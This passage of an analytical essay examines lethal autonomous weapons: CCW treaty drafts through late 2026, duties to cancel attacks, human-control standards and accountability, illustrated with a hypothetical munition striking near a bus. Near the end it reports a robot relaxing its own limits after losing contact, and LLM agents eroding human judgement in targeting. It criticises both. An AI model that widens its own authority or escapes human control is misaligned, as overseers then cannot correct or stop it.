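According to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, collected by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, the experts began 2025 with a draft dated 26 November 2024. Updates to its first three parts followed in March, and a new version of the whole text on 12 May. In early September there were two revisions of the opening part, which contains the definition, and a note from the chair on the weapons' critical functions, so the experts were still working on what counts as a LAWS.

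Western governments also backed rival papers. Eleven European states, including France and Germany, submitted one on the "human element". Britain, the United States and nine other states, including Australia, Japan and Poland, proposed draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. This split helps explain why a shared draft would rely on flexible phrases such as "context-appropriate" and "and/or".

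The December wording is provisional. The draft carries the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government can reopen the clause while the talks continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Jurist reports that the parties to the CCW, at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete.

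The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence interests.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most of the participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about 77% of its parties, though being open to negotiations commits a government to very little.

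Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". This is partly justified, because the experts' earlier task was to work on "a set of elements of an instrument", and they are now to draft the instrument itself. But neither mandate settled whether the instrument would be binding, the point on which governments disagree most.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and objected that it delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The December draft does recommend restricting LAWS to "military objects", which, taken literally, would exclude attacks on soldiers. However, this restriction, like the deactivation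 clause, is only something states "should" adopt.

If a binding protocol kept the verb "should" and the words "and/or", a state could therefore ratify it and still field autonomous weapons that nobody can stop or recall. Strengthening either wording would require consensus, so the military powers that opposed a treaty mandate in November, including the United States and Russia, would have to agree.

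## Is an off switch enough for lawful and accountable use?

Existing law already requires armies to stop some attacks, whether or not a new treaty requires an off switch. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), written by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, treats the precautions in Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

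An off switch makes it possible to obey this rule, but someone also needs a reason to press it. The article does not specify how hard anyone must look for one.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two views. Some states and experts read the rule together with Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. They infer that someone must directly supervise the weapon and be able to call off the attack. Others reply that an attacker need take only feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On this view, commanders must act on what they can learn, but they need not keep a camera constantly on the target area.

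Jenks and Liivoja (2018), in *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, argue that the duty of constant care is wider than the rules on attacks. It covers any movement or manoeuvre with a view to combat, so it would apply to a drone's flight as well as its strike. They cite a study group of the International Law Association that called it a "positive and continuous obligation" to reduce risk. This supports the case for watching, but a commander might also meet a continuous duty by choosing a place where little is likely to change. Jenks and Liivoja add that the duty could even favour autonomy. If self-driving military vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely driven ones, states that owned them might have to use them. (They were discussing functions such as navigation, not the choice of targets.)

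### A bus enters the target area

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to spend an hour searching a stretch of road for armoured vehicles. At launch, a reconnaissance drone shows no civilians there. The munition loses its link at minute 20. At minute 30 a bus with 40 passengers stops beside a tank, and two minutes later the munition hits the tank. The tank is a lawful target, but the expected deaths on the bus are excessive.

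If the law requires somebody to keep watching, the attacker was in breach from minute 20, when the munition kept searching and nobody could stop it. If it requires people to act only on what they can learn, nobody broke the duty to cancel, because nobody knew about the bus. Whether the attacker broke the law would then depend on whether the commander should have foreseen the bus at launch. If the bus ran to a timetable, the commander could have found this out and had the search end before the bus was due.

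The case changes if a soldier on a nearby hill sees the bus and radios headquarters. The danger is now apparent to the attacking force, but nobody can reach the munition. A duty limited to feasible precautions would excuse the force for not stopping it, though an investigator could still ask why there was no second channel to it.

In another version, the munition's own software correctly labels the bus but has no instruction to stop for buses. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from the system itself. The munition is unlawful by that standard. The concession is significant because Jensen otherwise defends autonomous weapons and denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting.

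Jensen also accepts that some attacks, such as firing a shell, cannot be stopped after launch, and applies the duty to cancel only until launch. For a loitering munition, how long the duty lasts therefore depends on what counts as launching the attack. The commander's duty ends before the search starts if the attack begins when the munition leaves its tube, but covers the whole search if the attack begins with the final dive.

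States have not settled when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues suggest asking when people first come into direct danger, which could be as early as activation. They also note that the land-mine protocol treats laying a mine as using it, and activation is probably the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. Even if the attack begins at activation, the duty under Article 57 need not end then. The article covers suspending an attack as well as cancelling it, which makes most sense if the duty continues after the attack has begun.

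### Limits fixed in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that limits on target, place and time can replace live supervision. In their view humans are never really out of the loop, because somebody decides where to send the weapon and what it may do, and makes the judgement that the law requires at that earlier stage.

For example, engineers could program a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target, which the commander could adjust before launch. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If an attack would exceed the limit, the weapon would break off or request guidance from a person. A limit of one would have saved the bus if the munition could detect that people were aboard. Because the link was down, the munition could not have requested guidance and would have had to break off.

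They also accept that limits go out of date. The longer the time since the last human input, the greater the risk of results that the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the stretch of road at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived within t minutes of the commander's last look is

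1 − e^(−t/120)

This probability is 4% after 5 minutes, 15% after 20 minutes and 39% after an hour. In a patch of sea that a civilian ship enters once every hundred hours, it would be only 1% after an hour. Limits fixed in advance are therefore a much better substitute for supervision at sea than on the road.

The best argument for this position is that fixed limits work without a link to an operator, and that banning unsupervised weapons could leave an army with more harmful ones. Schmitt and Thurnher also rely on an existing rule that an attacker must choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm, if this sacrifices no military advantage. Under that rule, a commander with a fibre-optic drone within range of the road might have had to use it, because its operator would have seen the bus. But the rule applies only to weapons that are readily available, so an army that never bought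 such drones would not have to use them.

Jensen argues that the law requires an analysis that a machine might one day do as well as a person. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself".

### A person able to intervene throughout

In a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for the law of war, Maya Brehm calls for "active and constant" human control over each attack. She bases this on human dignity and human rights, but accepts that "frequent, periodic" control may be enough in combat. If someone had been required to check the road every five minutes, the munition would have had to stop searching by minute 25, and the bus would have been safe.

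A strong argument for this position is that a duty to act on what becomes apparent protects few people if an army can avoid that duty by arranging not to learn anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, make a related objection to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control at the planning stage. They argue that this view separates the state's duty of care from its ability to influence what happens.

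They also point out that machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers have deliberately tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches. Even if a weapon made fewer errors overall than soldiers do, a person watching it might catch some of those it did make.

The main drawback of a strict rule is that it would forbid weapons such as the unguided torpedo, even in empty water where an operator would have nothing to correct. It would also let an enemy disable a weapon by jamming its link, though that risk may be acceptable over a road that civilians use. Research on takeovers suggests that a person with a working link may still react too late, so a rule that only requires somebody to be present could create a false sense of safety.

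### Requirements that vary with the weapon

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, reject a single rule for all weapons. They want people to keep three roles. A "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. An "accountability attractor" has enough control for a court to hold that person criminally responsible. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a person, not a machine, decides about human life.

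Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) sets out five levels of control, adapted from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. These levels are separate from the French L0–L5 scale. The last column gives the position in their 2021 article.

| Level | What the person does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
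| L3 | Approves a target that software has selected | As an agreed exception, for example for targets that people identified during planning |
| L4 | Watches and can override the weapon | As an agreed exception, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| L5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Only if the area and time are so narrow that people have in effect chosen the targets |

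An exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. Loitering, learning and swarming all favour L1 or L2. A person would therefore have to choose each target for the munition over the road, and it would not have been allowed to select the tank after losing contact.

Britain's Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a box the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline but would not make it an exception. An earlier version worked only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This shows that a major user of the missile did not always consider a box sufficient, although one campaign's rules do not establish what the law requires everywhere.

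This approach puts supervision where a bus is most likely to appear. Its political weakness is that states would have to agree on every exception. In a forum that works by consensus, one government could block an exception and leave other countries' weapons prohibited, so military powers would have little reason to join such a treaty.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose new law, whereas Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in existing law to how much human involvement it requires. The present rules seem better read as requiring only feasible precautions, since armed forces have long used missiles and torpedoes that nobody can recall. But this reading protects civilians adequately only if commanders set tighter limits on a weapon's targets, area and time when they cannot watch it.

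### Who answers for the deaths on the bus?

The commander who activated autonomous mode is the obvious person to hold responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that anyone who uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, in an area where the two are mixed, commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Losing contact with the weapon later would be no defence, because the decision to use it was already unlawful at launch.

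Blame is harder to assign if the launch seemed reasonable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this commander neither wanted nor expected to kill bus passengers. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. By this test, the commander who ordered the search of the road might control the destruction of a tank, but not the passengers' deaths, because in most similar situations no bus would have come. The operator, the engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could also argue that they had a limited role or could not have predicted the result. Lawyers call this difficulty in holding anyone responsible an accountability gap.

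The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks careful commanders can avoid the problem by using autonomous weapons only where they can tell that the harm will be permissible. If they use them elsewhere, they are responsible for the result. Her argument works well when the commander could have foreseen the harm, for example by checking a bus timetable, but less well when nobody could have predicted that a bus would be there.

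*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to another objection, from the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who compares mistakes made with autonomous weapons to human ones. A pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier might also lack the intent that a war crime requires. The comparison is fair for a single strike but weaker for a software fault that exists in every copy of a munition, because the same mistake can kill people in many places before anybody corrects it.

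Command responsibility is a separate rule that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that this rule requires an underlying crime. A robot cannot form intent, so its attack on the tank might not count as one. The commander could still be guilty because of the original order, or because a human subordinate committed a crime, but probably not because the robot "committed" one.

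Schmitt and Thurnher call it "spurious" to suggest that designers could be liable for war crimes, unless they built the weapon to commit them. That seems right for most engineers. But if a designer programmed a munition to keep searching after losing its link, and the commander could not change this setting, the designer made one of the decisions that led to any resulting deaths.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation if they break international law, even if no individual is guilty. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats state and individual responsibility as complementary. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that one cannot replace the other, and cite the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". But state responsibility depends on a breach.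 If the launch was lawful and nobody broke the duty to cancel, the state might owe the victims nothing. Some writers would make states pay for all civilian damage from autonomous weapons, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to this as a substitute for criminal responsibility, but their objection does not rule it out as an addition.

Jensen points to another option, which the law professor Laura Dickinson calls administrative accountability. It includes inquiries, disciplinary measures and reforms, and does not require proof of criminal intent. This may be the most useful response to harm during a lost link, because an inquiry can lead an army to change what its weapons do when they lose contact. Its weakness is that the army usually investigates itself.

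All of these routes need evidence, and a loitering munition destroys its own log when it explodes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use depends partly on being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people responsible. For the munition over the road, this would mean keeping a record of at least the limits the commander set, the software version and the time the link failed.

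### When an operator fails to stop an attack

Suppose instead that the link works, and an operator sees the bus arrive but does nothing. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the war crimes provisions on unlawful attacks describe acts, not failures to act. A prosecutor would therefore need another legal basis, such as the doctrine of commission by omission, which treats people who had a legal duty to prevent a harm, and could have done so, as if they had caused it. The usual example is a parent who lets a child starve.

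In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), the legal scholar Marta Bo examines whether this doctrine can cover autonomous weapons. According to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, Bo expects failures to stop supervised weapons to be among the most common situations in which these weapons cause violations.

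The doctrine would give different results for different operators. An operator who lost the link at minute 20 had no power to act. An operator who watched the bus for two minutes with a working stop button had the power and the knowledge. An operator who was looking at another robot had the power but did not know, which might be negligence but would rarely amount to intent. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack, so a commander's orders should.

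### Supervisors in name only

An operator can also take the blame for an attack they had no real chance of stopping. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If one of an operator's six robots attacked a bus while the operator was busy with another robot, the unit's records would still list the operator as the attacking robot's supervisor.

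Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that fast weapons may reduce supervision to an "illusion" of control. Their own demand for an "accountability attractor", a person who can be held responsible, could make the problem worse if a defence ministry met it simply by putting a name on a duty roster. Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives a better standard, which is that control must preserve the conditions for criminal responsibility, in particular the person's ability to foresee and influence the act.

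Applied consistently, this standard protects operators as well as victims. Investigators could use a log of each attack to check whether the operator had a current picture, a working link and enough time to act. If any of these was missing, they should look at whoever set the workload or bought the equipment. Disciplinary boards may be less careful than courts. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director after the second Patriot shootdown is a possible example.

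### From human control to human command

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in papers from 2013. The phrase appealed to governments partly because it was vague. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list four elements that definitions tend to share: trained and informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable weapon, and a system of accountability.

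Hepworth and colleagues in Australia want to replace control with mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and desired result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that constant oversight gives an enemy a link to attack and loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so Hepworth and colleagues think there is always a human chain of responsibility, even when nobody is watching.

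They illustrate this with an invented story about an unarmed ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The message fails to get through, so the robot relaxes its limits and takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

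The detour was sensible, but the story may also contain the strongest objection to the proposal. The robot widened its own authority when it lost contact, which is the hardest lost-link response to defend in a weapon. An armed robot might be ordered to destroy a tank but hold fire if civilians are nearby. If it lost contact and, by the same reasoning, relaxed the second instruction to achieve the first, it would attack the tank even with civilians nearby.

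Human subordinates also reinterpret orders, but they can understand why a limit exists, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a foundation of mission command, does not carry over to machines. They think a commander's confidence in a tested system may be enough. That confidence might justify giving the robot a task, but it does not make the robot answerable for exceeding its orders.

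*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that an off switch is enough, although it is about software agents built on large language models, not armed robots. These agents combine battlefield data and help manage operations. They are attractive because they can take the initiative and interpret goals given in plain language, but Davidovic argues that the same abilities leave human judgement with little effect in the parts of an operation that the agents handle. If a commander says "stop the armoured column" and the software works out what belongs to the column, the commander has approved the goal without choosing the targets.

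Hepworth and colleagues could answer that a robot should act only within tested bounds, some of which should never move. A robot could be allowed to change its route and speed while its permitted targets, area, time and risk to civilians stayed fixed until a person changed them. That would meet much of the objection. But for the use of force, it would also bring "meaningful human command" close to what Schmitt and Thurnher proposed in 2013, and it would not protect a bus that the robot failed to recognise.
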